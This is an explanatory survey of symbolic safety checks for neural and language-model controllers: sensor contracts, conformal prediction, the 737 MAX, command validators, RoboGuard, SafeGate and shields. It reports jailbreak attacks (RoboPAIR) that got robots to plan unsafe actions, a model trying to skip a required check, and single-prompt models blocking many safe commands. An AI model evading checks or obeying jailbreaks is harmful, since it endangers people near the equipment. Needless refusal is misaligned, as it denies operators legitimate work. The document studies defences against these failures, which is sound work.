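Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading. The full test had 50 cases, including the 30 that form the pairs, and 33 of the 50 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small refused everything and scored 66 per cent, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34 per cent. Neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, and a test with mostly safe cases would have reversed their ranking.

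Adding the state helped three models, but Llama 3.1 still refused 94 per cent of the 50 cases and so solved no pairs. To test whether the models were responding to the values, Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair. Mistral Small then reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in four and Llama in one. The models were therefore using the state, but the test cannot distinguish reasoning about it from pattern matching.

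All four models are small and far behind the strongest systems now available, so the result of 13 out of 15 is weak evidence of how well a current model would do with the state. The failure without the state is more likely to carry over to stronger models, because they would be missing the same information.

An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 50 cases and all 15 pairs right. This shows that the rules and the state together contain enough information to settle every case, and that the program applies the rules without error. It is not an independent test of safety, because Taukoor and colleagues used the same rules to decide which answers were correct. If a rule allowed filling up to 95 per cent when the real tank overflows at 90, the mistake would appear in both the program's answers and the answer key, and the program would still get a perfect score.

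The machine values in the test were also complete, current and correct, so the study doesn't measure the effect of stale or noisy values. Nobody carried out the commands on real or simulated equipment.

Some commands can be checked using only their text and the rules. If the speed limit is 500 RPM, a request for 900 RPM is wrong whatever the system's state. When Taukoor and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 35 out-of-range commands, it refused 8 without the permitted ranges and 32 with them. Content filters, which screen text for harmful requests, were given neither the rules nor the state. One filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of the 28 commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Another, Granite Guardian 3, flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

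Taukoor and colleagues recommend that the system first translate the command, then read the machine's state from a trusted source, then check every applicable rule. The state must stay valid until the command runs. If the light curtain is clear during the check but someone reaches through it a second later, the approval no longer applies.

### Contracts and the value "unknown"

Even when a source is trusted, its outputs need to be defined. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a contract for each interface between a neural component and a symbolic one. The contract specifies the vocabulary and units, how long a fact remains valid, how uncertain it is and where it came from. It also lists the assumptions under which the component should work, such as those about lighting or sensor quality, and the properties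 its outputs should have when those assumptions hold.

For the gauge camera, the contract might assume that the lamp is on, the glass is free of steam and the image is less than 200 milliseconds old. It might then guarantee a reading within one litre of the true level in 99 per cent of images. Engineers could lower the limit on the reading from 99 litres to 98 to allow for the error.

Zheng and colleagues point out that such a contract is not a formal guarantee by itself. The promise about accuracy still needs evidence, and something has to check the assumptions while the plant is running. A current sensor can confirm that the lamp is on, but deciding whether steam has fogged the glass is another perception task, with its own errors.

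Each fact can be stored with its source and a confidence score. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026), a proposal from engineers at Bosch, describes a robot that fastens screws but reports no tests of it. A vision-language model, which interprets images in words, estimates that a screw has an M3 thread, with a confidence of 0.70. The hole's thread size comes from the design files, with a confidence of 1.00. The system looks up the torque limit of 0.6 newton metres in a table using the hole's thread size and material, so a misread image cannot change the limit.

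Two weaknesses remain. First, the planner's check of whether the screw fits the hole returns only "True", although the result depends on the 0.70 estimate. Wickramarachchi and colleagues say that the planner can hold back facts with low confidence, but their example includes no threshold for doing so. Second, the 1.00 describes the design file rather than the part on the bench, so if someone has loaded the file for a different product, the robot will apply the wrong limit with a confidence of 1.00.

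When a contract's assumptions fail, Zheng and colleagues want the component to report "unknown" instead of its best guess. The wording of the rules then matters. "Open the inlet only if `level_ok` is true" and "open the inlet unless `level_high` is true" are equivalent as long as the level is known. If the camera fails and neither symbol has a value, the first rule keeps the inlet closed and the second opens it. It is easy to write the second form by mistake because Prolog and many other rule languages treat a statement as false if the program cannot derive it. A checker should therefore require positive evidence that an action is safe.

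Treating "unknown" as unsafe works only if some action is safe whatever the truth is. If the tank must never overflow, closing the inlet is such an action. If the tank must also never run dry, neither opening nor closing the inlet is safe when the level is unknown, and the engineers need another response, such as closing the inlet and cutting off the hot-water supply. A component that reports "unknown" too often also stops the plant too often, which gives operators a reason to bypass it.

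### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding which labels are plausible. It works with any network and needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that engineers did not use in training. For each example, they compute an error score, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label. They then choose a cut-off that is at least as high as nearly all of these scores. For a new input, the prediction set $C(X)$ contains every label whose error score would be no higher than the cut-off if that label were correct.

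With $n$ calibration examples and a tolerated error rate $\varepsilon$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$ rounded up. The method then guarantees

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

where $X_{n+1}$ is the new input and $Y_{n+1}$ its true label. The assumption is exchangeability: the calibration examples and the new one must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. The proof takes one step. If every order is equally likely, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The network can be poor without affecting the guarantee, but the sets will then be large.

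A fictional warehouse cart uses a camera to decide whether the path ahead is clear or blocked by a person or a pallet. Engineers collect 999 labelled images, each from a different trip, and tolerate an error rate of 1 per cent. The cut-off is then the 990th smallest error score. If that score is 0.93, the prediction set contains every label the network gives a probability of at least 0.07.

On one image the network gives 0.90 to "clear", 0.08 to "person" and 0.02 to "pallet", and the prediction set is {clear, person}. The cart may move only if every label in the set permits it, so it stops. A system that used only the most likely label would let it move. On the next image the scores are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The set is {clear}, so the cart moves.

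The checker can approve a move into an obstacle only if the true label is missing from the set, so the probability of such an approval is at most 1 per cent per image. If a rule depends on several facts, the upper bounds on their error rates add up, so five facts at 1 per cent each give a bound of 5 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

The guarantee is an average over all images, so if people appear in only one image in 200, the sets could miss every person and still be right 99.5 per cent of the time. The engineers can fix this by calibrating the label "person" separately on images of people, using at least 99 of them for an error rate of 1 per cent. With fewer, the method has to include "person" in every set, so the cart never moves.

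The bound also does not cover a whole journey. At ten images a second, a 1 per cent error rate allows 360 errors an hour. Consecutive images look alike, so a network that fails to recognise a crouching person in one image will probably fail in the next twenty.

The most serious limit is distribution shift. If the engineers collected the calibration images by day and the cart now works at night, the old and new images are no longer exchangeable, and the method no longer guarantees its error rate. The sets may not grow to signal the problem, because a network that is confidently wrong produces small, wrong sets. Some variants reweight the calibration data to correct for the shift, but they need a good estimate of how conditions have changed. A safety argument therefore has to assume that new images still resemble the calibration images, and the contract should include this assumption and a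 way to check it.

Zheng and colleagues suggest including conformal error bounds in contracts and point to recent work on bounds that vary with the state of the system. Such bounds could be wide in fog and narrow in clear air, whereas a single average bound would be wrong in both.

### More than one sensor

Redundant sensors can reveal a false fact even when its cause is unknown. If two level sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, the system can use the middle value, which lies between the two good readings if only one sensor is faulty.

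Redundant sensors give much less protection when their faults share a cause. If each of two sensors is wrong one time in 1,000 and their faults are independent, both will be wrong at once one time in a million. If a tenth of the faults have a cause that affects both sensors, both will be wrong about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Steam can fog two cameras at once, and one bad maintenance procedure can miscalibrate every sensor in the plant. Two networks trained on the same images are also likely to make some of the same errors.

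The Boeing 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when automatic logic relies on one sensor, although no neural network was involved. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did so when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was high. MCAS was a fixed rule with direct authority over a control surface, but it issued its own commands rather than checking those of another system.

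Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both accidents, the rule acted on a false fact. According to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor activated MCAS. When the pilots countered it with the electric trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser a further step, regardless of its current position. The steps added up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

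The sensors failed for different reasons. The final Indonesian report, which the FAA quotes, found that a repair had left the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor miscalibrated and that nobody had noticed. The error was 21 degrees, according to Keneally's *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (2019). The final Ethiopian report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, lists repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS "due to erroneous AOA input" as part of the most probable cause. Ethiopian authorities blamed an electrical problem for the bad reading, according to AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023). US accident investigators at the NTSB concluded instead that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Under either explanation, a design that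 compared the aircraft's two sensors could have exposed the false reading.

The aircraft already had two angle-of-attack sensors, and Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show a cockpit message when they disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. After the first accident, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure, but the second accident happened four months later. The FAA then required a design in which safety would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure.

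The new software compares both sensors and stops MCAS from using their readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. An error of 21 degrees would far exceed that limit. Boeing also reduced what MCAS can do if a false reading gets through. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must stop while the pilots can still raise the nose.

With only two sensors, the software cannot tell which reading is false when they disagree, so it has to turn MCAS off. The aircraft can fly safely without it. MCAS was meant to make the control column feel heavy enough in unusual manoeuvres, and tests by Boeing and the FAA found that the aircraft's stall behaviour met the regulations with or without it.

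## Checking a language model's commands before they reach the equipment

Suppose the tank's sensors are right and an operator types "switch the heater on". A language model turns the sentence into a command, and a symbolic checker decides whether the command reaches the heater. Many designs for this job use a feedback loop like the one that Kong and colleagues propose for Sudoku, with a fallback action in place of the solver:

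1. The model receives the request (or a fault report), the current readings and a list of the commands the equipment accepts. It returns a structured command, such as `heater_on(power=100)`.
2. The checker reads the plant's state from the sensors and tests the command, starting with the tests that need the least computation. It checks the syntax, the permitted range, the interlocks, the order relative to other commands and, if it has a simulator, the predicted outcome.
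3. If the command passes every test, the checker sends it to the equipment.
4. If the command fails a test, the checker returns the rule it would break and the relevant readings, and the model proposes another command.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, or at a deadline, the fallback acts.

*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (2024) proposed an industrial control loop that tests a language model's commands on a simulated copy of the plant before they reach the equipment.

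### The heater at 40 °C and at 92 °C

The tank holds 60 litres of water at 40 °C, and the model outputs `heater_on(power=100)`. The syntax is valid, the power is between 0 and 100 per cent, the tank isn't empty and the water is below 90 °C. But the command doesn't specify when to switch the heater off. A 6-kilowatt heater warms 60 litres by about 1.4 °C a minute, so in a simulation of the next hour the water passes 90 °C after about 35 minutes. The checker rejects the command and returns that result to the model. The model then outputs `heater_on(power=100, until=60)`, which switches the heater off at 60 °C, and the checker accepts it.

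At 92 °C the original command breaks an interlock, so the checker rejects it without running the simulation and returns "heater must stay off at 90 °C or above; water is at 92 °C". The model might then propose letting in cold water, which the checker would test against the 100-litre limit, or it might repeat the rejected command until its attempts run out. Because the water is already too hot, the fallback should switch off the heater, if it is on, without waiting for the model.

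The deadline for the model's answer has to be based on the plant's physical timing. If a tank with a 100-litre limit holds 60 litres, and its inlet adds two litres a second and takes three seconds to close, the fallback must start closing the inlet within 17 seconds. A model that needs half a minute to find a good answer is too slow.

### What retries can and cannot fix

A retry is more useful if the model is told what went wrong. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a model writes a list of control rules and a verifier computes how badly the list can fail. For each of up to three failed requirements, the feedback lists the states from which a run is most likely to enter a situation it can't recover from, the rule that applied in each state and the risk of every action there. It leaves out the best action so that the model doesn't just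 hard-code it. In one example, the model responded by adding a condition that excluded risky moves wherever the rule applied.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports that feedback repaired most errors in plans for systems with several machines. Most of the remaining failures were plans that still broke a complex timing constraint after the last attempt. Other plans passed every check but no longer did what the user had asked, because the loop pushes the model to satisfy the specification, which may not include everything the operator wanted. In one case, a user asked for two trucks to drive to their targets in parallel, and the first plan was rejected because it risked a collision. The model then sent the trucks safely, one after the other. The tank's model could similarly answer a rejected request for hot water with a command to leave the heater off.

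Retries do no harm if the checker is sound, because it rejects every bad command. If the checker sometimes makes mistakes, each retry is another chance for a bad command to get through. For example, a checker that has an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting each bad command will accept at least one out of five about 5 per cent of the time.

Whether the check has the final say depends on what the system does after the last failed attempt. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a fallback for this situation, but its two experiments did not follow it, and their validators were only advisory. In one experiment, a model planned a route through a state machine, a diagram of a plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. After five failed corrections, the system selected the last route anyway. In the other, a model controlled two small laboratory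 heaters, and after a fixed number of rounds the system applied the best command it had, whether or not that command had passed.

In the heater experiment, the real heaters kept running during each retry, so the readings no longer matched the expected state, and this often led to further retries. A decision took 34 seconds on average on the real heaters and 12 seconds in simulation. An ordinary PID controller, which computes its correction from the size, duration and rate of change of the error, kept the temperature closer to its target. The average error with GPT-3.5 was about 35 per cent larger than the PID controller's on the real heaters and about three times as large in simulation.

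### What each kind of check can prove

A rule table compares a command with the current readings. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, use a one-line rule for a mobile robot with a laser scanner. The robot may move a distance $d$ only if

$$l(\theta) - |d| \ge c \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [-r, r]$$

where $l(\theta)$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle in direction $\theta$, $r$ is how far to each side the rule looks and $c$ is the required clearance. With an obstacle 900 millimetres ahead and a clearance of 150, the rule forbids a move of 800. Zhang and colleagues chose fixed rules because they are fast, predictable and easy to explain, and because there is little data on unsafe behaviour from which a network could learn. The rule covers only moves, on the assumption that turning is always safe, which is true of a round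 robot but not of a long one in a narrow corridor.

A rule table of this kind is sound with respect to its own rules and the readings it receives. It cannot check the order of commands unless someone adds a record of what happened earlier. Temporal logic provides a way to write rules about order. Suppose the tank also has a drain for cleaning, and nobody may heat it between draining and refilling:

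$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{drain} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{heat} \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{fill})\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathbf{W}$ means "until, if that ever happens". The formula therefore means that after any draining there must be no heating until the tank has been filled. Software can turn it into an automaton, a small machine that reads a plan one action at a time and moves between states:

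| Current state | after drain | after fill | after heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ready | drained | ready | ready |
| drained | drained | ready | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

From the state "ready", the plan "heat, drain, fill, heat" leads to the states ready, drained, ready, ready, so the checker accepts it. The plan "heat, drain, heat, fill" contains the same four actions but leads to ready, drained, violated, violated. The checker rejects it and can report to the model that the third action caused the violation.

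This check is exact for the formula, but it tests the names of actions rather than their effects. If the inlet sticks shut, "fill" still moves the automaton to "ready" while the tank stays empty. Plans with branches need a further step. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a system for software agents, turns a plan written in restricted program code into a state machine and checks it against temporal rules before any part of the plan runs. If the system finds a path that breaks a rule, the planner can use that path to revise the plan.

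A constraint solver such as Z3 can check many possible states at once. It looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, so a checker can use it to search for a violation. Suppose the level is between 59 and 61 litres, the inflow is at most two litres a second, and the model's command would keep the inlet open for 19 seconds, including the time it takes to close. The level cannot exceed 99 litres, so the solver proves that no overflow is possible. For 20 seconds, it finds an overflow in which the level starts at 61 litres and reaches 101 at the maximum inflow. When the solver finds no violation, the proof covers every case within the stated ranges but none outside them.

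Simulation can handle physics that is too complicated for a solver, but each run covers only one possible sequence of events. The 35-minute forecast for the tank assumes that nobody draws water. If someone draws half the water at the start, the rest reaches 90 °C in about 17 minutes. A simulation can therefore show that a command is unsafe in the model of the plant, but a few good runs cannot show that it is safe.

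Engineers are more likely to find a violation in simulation if they search for inputs that cause one. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives a language model the names of a simulated car's inputs and a rule that its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The model chose full throttle and no braking, and the car broke the rule in the first simulation. Because the language model only chooses what to simulate, a poor choice may miss a violation but cannot cause a false report of one.

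A language model's forecast is a poor substitute for a simulation. In one example from Vyas and Mercangöz, a model's prediction of a heater's temperature after 30 seconds was 3.3 degrees higher than the one from the physical equations.

### Recovering from faults in a simulated plant

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) presents a full control loop for process plants, including the fallback. A conventional monitor detects and identifies a fault. One language model chooses which operating state the plant should move to, and another chooses the commands that will take it there. A digital twin, a simulation matched to the particular plant, then runs these commands with the fault present. A validator checks the result against interlocks, operating limits, recovery time and how fast valves and pumps can move. The validator consists mainly of fixed rules and calculations,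 though a language model may write some of the feedback after a rejection. If the models find no acceptable command in time, a separate safety system takes over.

The tests used only simulated equipment. A mixing module had four tanks, a main pump, a bypass pump and on-off valves, and the researchers ran each of five faults ten times. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault.)

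GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that was needed, but it sometimes switched on others. When the main pump was degraded, 71 of the model's 184 activations were wrong, because it kept starting that pump after the planner had decided how to handle the fault. Retries fixed 44 per cent of the runs that needed correction in that scenario, 33 per cent of those with a faulty sensor, and all of those with the other three faults. Feedback seems to correct occasional mistakes much better than ones the model makes consistently.

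The second plant was a chemical reactor in which PID controllers already regulated temperature, level and inflow. The model could change only the controllers' targets. When deposits built up and weakened the cooling, the temperature kept rising although the cooling valve was almost fully open. The command that passed validation reduced the inflow, so the reactor produced less heat but also less product. Across three faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. When the cooling valve was stuck almost closed, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only four of ten runs, and retries did not help in the other six.

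These success rates measure how useful the models are, but they are little evidence of how safe the plant is. Vyas and colleagues count a reactor run as a failure if the fallback has to take over, even if the fallback keeps the plant running. They don't report how many safe commands the validator refused or whether it accepted any unsafe ones. Both models are also small and much less capable than the strongest current ones, so the failure rates may already be out of date.

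The study doesn't compare the language model with a conventional recovery method. This matters most for the mixing module, where the model had to look up and return the plant database's list of pumps and valves for each operating state. An ordinary program could do this without adding pumps that aren't on the list. Vyas and colleagues say that the language model isn't meant to replace such programs. They think it could be useful for interpreting written fault descriptions, balancing several targets or explaining decisions to operators. The reactor is a better test of that claim, though a conventional optimiser could also choose the targets.

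The validator depends on a correct diagnosis, because the digital twin simulates the fault that the monitor reports. If the monitor reports a degraded pump when a pipe is leaking, the validator tests the commands against the wrong fault. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge that the twin can test commands only against faults that engineers have modelled.

### When a language model helps write the rules

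A process plant has a fixed list of interlocks, but nobody can write a rule in advance for every place where an office robot may meet a person, an open door or a hammer. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which uses a language model to write the rules for each scene. The designer supplies three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. GPT-4o combines these with a map of nearby places and objects to write temporal-logic formulas such as $\mathbf{G}(\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region\_1}))$, meaning "never go to region 1". An automaton then checks another GPT-4o model's plan against the formulas. If the plan fails, RoboGuard withholds it and returns only the safety formula.

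The model that writes RoboGuard's rules never receives the user's request, so a user can't prompt it to write weaker ones. Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. They used 70 harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, and tried each in three simulated environments. Without RoboGuard, the robot produced unsafe plans in 92.3 per cent of cases when attacked with RoboPAIR, a program that rewrites a request until the model complies. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3 per cent, or 5.2 per cent when the attacker could see its rules and map and adapt the attack to them.

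RoboGuard allowed all ten safe tasks in the simulations. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests and again allowed ten safe tasks. In one run, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, the language model wrote a rule against approaching them, and the automaton blocked the rest of the plan.

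Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the checking stage always returns something that satisfies the formulas, whatever plan it receives. The proof does not cover whether the formulas are right, so the remaining failures came from missing or wrong formulas, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In a separate test, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent when the model had to write formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7 per cent when its output was also made more random.

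*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, in which a language model lists a command's possible hazards and any missing information. The system then matches each hazard to a human-written template. Fixed rules reject the command if it has a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, defer it to a person if important information is missing or a hazard has no template, and otherwise authorise it.

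For an authorised command, the templates supply conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. A Z3-based verifier steps through the plan and checks them all, and a monitor checks them again while the robot moves.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four other methods on a synthetic benchmark of 230 robot commands. SELP, like RoboGuard, checks plans against logical constraints. The other two methods ask a language model for a verdict in a single prompt. The results for the clearly safe and clearly unsafe commands were:

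| Method | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Safe commands blocked (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, single prompt | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

RoboGuard did much worse in this comparison than in its own tests, partly because the hazards were different. The rule "do not harm anyone" plainly covers the actions requested in a jailbreak. Many of the new commands are dangerous because of what they leave out, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" when nobody knows what is in the bottle. A formula about forbidden places can't detect that danger. The developers of a competing system ran the comparison, so the exact figures need independent confirmation.

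SafeGate approved none of the benchmark's 100 unsafe commands, but its true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 3 per cent, even if those commands were a random sample of the ones the robot will receive. The benchmark tests only the stages up to the decision. Obi and colleagues tried the later stages, including the plan verifier and the monitor, on a real robot but describe the results only in words. These stages therefore have no published error rate, although they are the part of SafeGate most suited to a formal guarantee.

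Another weakness is that the fixed decision rules authorise a command whenever the language model lists no hazards and no missing information. A checker that required positive evidence of safety would refuse it. The weakness is visible in the results for ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask a person. SafeGate asked for only 28 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

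### A correct diagnosis with a bad action

A language model may identify a fault correctly and still recommend something that it has no authority to do, or that relies on a sensor known to be faulty. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, provide a way to test for this. They convert a model's advice into a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the authority under which the model is working. The record must then pass five tests:

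- the record is complete and valid;
- the evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state;
- the model has recognised the hazard well enough to justify the action;
- the plant's procedures and the model's authority permit the action;
- the predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A model that fails any of these tests gets no overall score for that action, so the tests work as hard constraints. Engineers write the plant's profile, a set of files that fixes how far into the future the consequence test extends, so a model can't pass by ignoring later harm.

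The tests also accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper actions. In one distillation column case, the model lacks the authority to act and must escalate. A benchmark that scored only diagnosis would not detect a model's attempt to adjust the column anyway, and it would give no credit to a model that was unsure of the fault and sensibly waited.

The five tests use fixed rules and calculations rather than a language model as the main judge. But ADMITBench is an offline evaluation tool and does not check commands sent to a running plant. Misra and colleagues have published two plant profiles, for a reactor and a distillation column. They have published no results for any model, so there are no hardware tests and no figures for how often ADMITBench refuses safe actions. Both profiles come from the same project, so it is unclear how well the method will work for plants that other people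 describe.

### Letting the model check itself

Because current language models can call other programs as tools, a designer could give the model a rule checker, a solver and a simulator and let it test its own commands. The model could then try several ideas before proposing one, so fewer of its proposals would be rejected, and it could choose the tool that suits the problem. A separate check may become less useful as models become more reliable at using tools.

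However, the model may then skip the tool, translate the problem wrongly or ignore the answer, which are the three failures that Kong and colleagues list. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks the actions of software agents. In one worked example, a model tries to skip a required check. The system blocks the call and returns a list of the available actions, and the model corrects itself over the next two steps. A single example doesn't show how often models skip checks, but this model could have continued without the check if it had been an optional tool.

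Even a model that rarely skips the check may skip it too often. Suppose that one command in 100 is bad and that the model fails to check one command in 1,000. If the two errors are independent, one command in 100,000 is both bad and unchecked, which is nearly one a day for a controller that issues a command every second. The errors may well be correlated, since an unusual reading or an urgent request could cause both. No proof about the solver would cover these commands, because the solver never receives them.

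The two approaches work well together. The model can use the solver as a tool while it plans, and the system can run the same solver again on the model's final proposal. But the final check must read the temperature directly from the thermometer and test the exact command that will go to the heater, because the model could be wrong about the temperature or the command.

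## Computing in advance which actions are safe

A checker that runs a solver or a simulation on every command may be too slow for a controller that issues one every second. A shield avoids this problem when the plant has a manageable number of states. Software works out which actions are safe in each state before the plant starts, so at run time the shield only has to look up the answer.

### Why checking one step ahead fails

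Suppose the tank's controller works in one-second steps, and each new inlet valve setting must last at least three steps because frequent switching wears out the valve. A closed inlet adds nothing, while an open one adds one or two litres a step, and the controller can't predict which. For now, nobody draws water. The numbers come from the tank example in Alshiekh and colleagues.

With 98 litres in the tank and the inlet closed, a checker that looks one step ahead permits opening the inlet, because the tank will hold at most 100 litres after that step. But the inlet then has to stay open for two more steps, and the level ends up between 101 and 104 litres. When the checker finally detects the coming overflow, closing the inlet would break the valve rule. Three steps can add six litres, so opening is safe only at 94 litres or below. (The original shield stops at 93, because its specification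 keeps the level strictly below 100.)

Looking three steps ahead would be enough for this tank. Other plants need a longer lookahead, and the engineers may not know how long. The method below doesn't require choosing a number of steps.

### Building a shield

1. Software translates the rules into an automaton, as it did for the rule about draining and heating. The valve rule for opening is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)$$

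where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The automaton keeps track of the valve's setting and how many more steps it must last.

2. Engineers describe the plant in a second automaton, which lists the levels that can follow each level when the inlet is open or closed. They can leave out everything that doesn't affect the rules, such as the heater's energy use. Where they are unsure what will happen, they list every possibility.

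3. Software combines the two automata. A combined state might be "96 litres, inlet open, two more steps to go". The full version of the tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper has 602 such states.

4. The software treats the result as a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and an imaginary opponent, the environment, chooses whether one or two litres flow in. The controller loses if it ever breaks a rule. Real water pipes aren't hostile, but a controller that can beat this opponent is safe against every sequence of events in the model.

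5. The software works backwards from the losing states. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that break no rule, and then repeatedly computes

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some } u \text{ gives } f(s,u,d) \in W_i \text{ for every } d \,\}$$

where $u$ is a valve setting that the rules permit and $d$ is the environment's choice. The first round removes the states in which the inlet must stay open and the level is 99 or 100 litres. The second removes 97 and 98 litres with two steps to go, since the next step could lead to a state that has just gone. The third round removes nothing, so the computation stops, and the remaining states are the safe set. The computation always stops, because the number of states is finite and every round except the last removes at least one.

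6. For each safe state, the software lists the actions that keep the plant in the safe set whatever the environment does:

| Inlet | Steps it must still stay that way | Safe levels (litres) | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 or 2 | up to 100 | keep closed |
| Closed | 0 | up to 100 | keep closed; open at 94 or below |
| Open | 2 | up to 96 | keep open |
| Open | 1 | up to 98 | keep open |
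| Open | 0 | up to 100 | close; keep open at 98 or below |

In the full version, people draw up to one litre a second and the tank must never run dry. Closing the inlet stops inflow for three steps, during which the tank could lose three litres. The shield therefore keeps the inlet open until the tank holds at least four litres.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields built this way have two properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the plant never breaks the specification, whatever the network proposes, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Minimal interference means that the shield forbids an action only if some plant that fits the model and the events so far could then break a rule, whatever the controller did afterwards.

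Minimal interference is relative to the model, so a crude model can produce a very restrictive shield. Suppose the engineers record the tank's level only in bands of ten litres: 91 to 100, 81 to 90 and so on. In this model, the water could rise a band at every step, since one litre is enough to carry it from 90 to 91. Three steps could raise it three bands, so the shield blocks opening the inlet above 70 litres. The shield is still correct and interferes as little as its model allows, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the tank's usable capacity out of reach whenever the inlet is closed.

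### Limiting the choice or replacing it

A shield can act before or after the network chooses. A preemptive shield acts before, giving the network a list of allowed actions to choose from. This is also called action masking, and it resembles the mask that Soleimani and colleagues applied to predicted actions. If a network gives a probability of 0.5 to full heater power, 0.3 to half power and 0.2 to off, and the shield forbids full power, the probabilities of half power and off are rescaled to 0.6 and 0.4.

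A post-posed shield checks the action the network chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. It works with any controller, including one that is already trained and cannot take a list of safe actions as input. Its weakness is that, in the basic construction, the shield's designer chooses an arbitrary safe replacement in advance for each case, which may waste energy or work against the network's objective.

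In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) favour the preemptive version where the network can use it, because the network remains free to optimise among the safe actions. Symbolic control also requires something outside the network to confirm that the chosen action is on the list of safe actions the network was given.

The network can still learn with either version. A plant and its shield together form another plant of the same mathematical kind, so a proof that a learning method finds the best policy still holds if two conditions are met. The network must have access to the shield's state, such as how many steps the valve must stay put, and a post-posed shield must not change how it picks replacements while the network is learning.

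### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on several simulated problems. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in every case they timed.

In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall. One grid also had a moving opponent to avoid, and the other had bombs on which the robot could stay for at most two steps. In a third test, a car learned to drive round a block. The shielded controllers never broke a rule and generally learned faster. The unshielded robots incurred penalties for breaking rules, and the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the run. In the tank test, learners found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

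The last test was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers. The shield enforced both rules without affecting the network's performance. The network received only images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator. The grid-world shields also used exact models. The experiments therefore show that a shield can leave performance intact, and can even help learning, when its facts and model are right, but they don't test what happens when either is wrong.

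### Limiting the risk when nothing is certain
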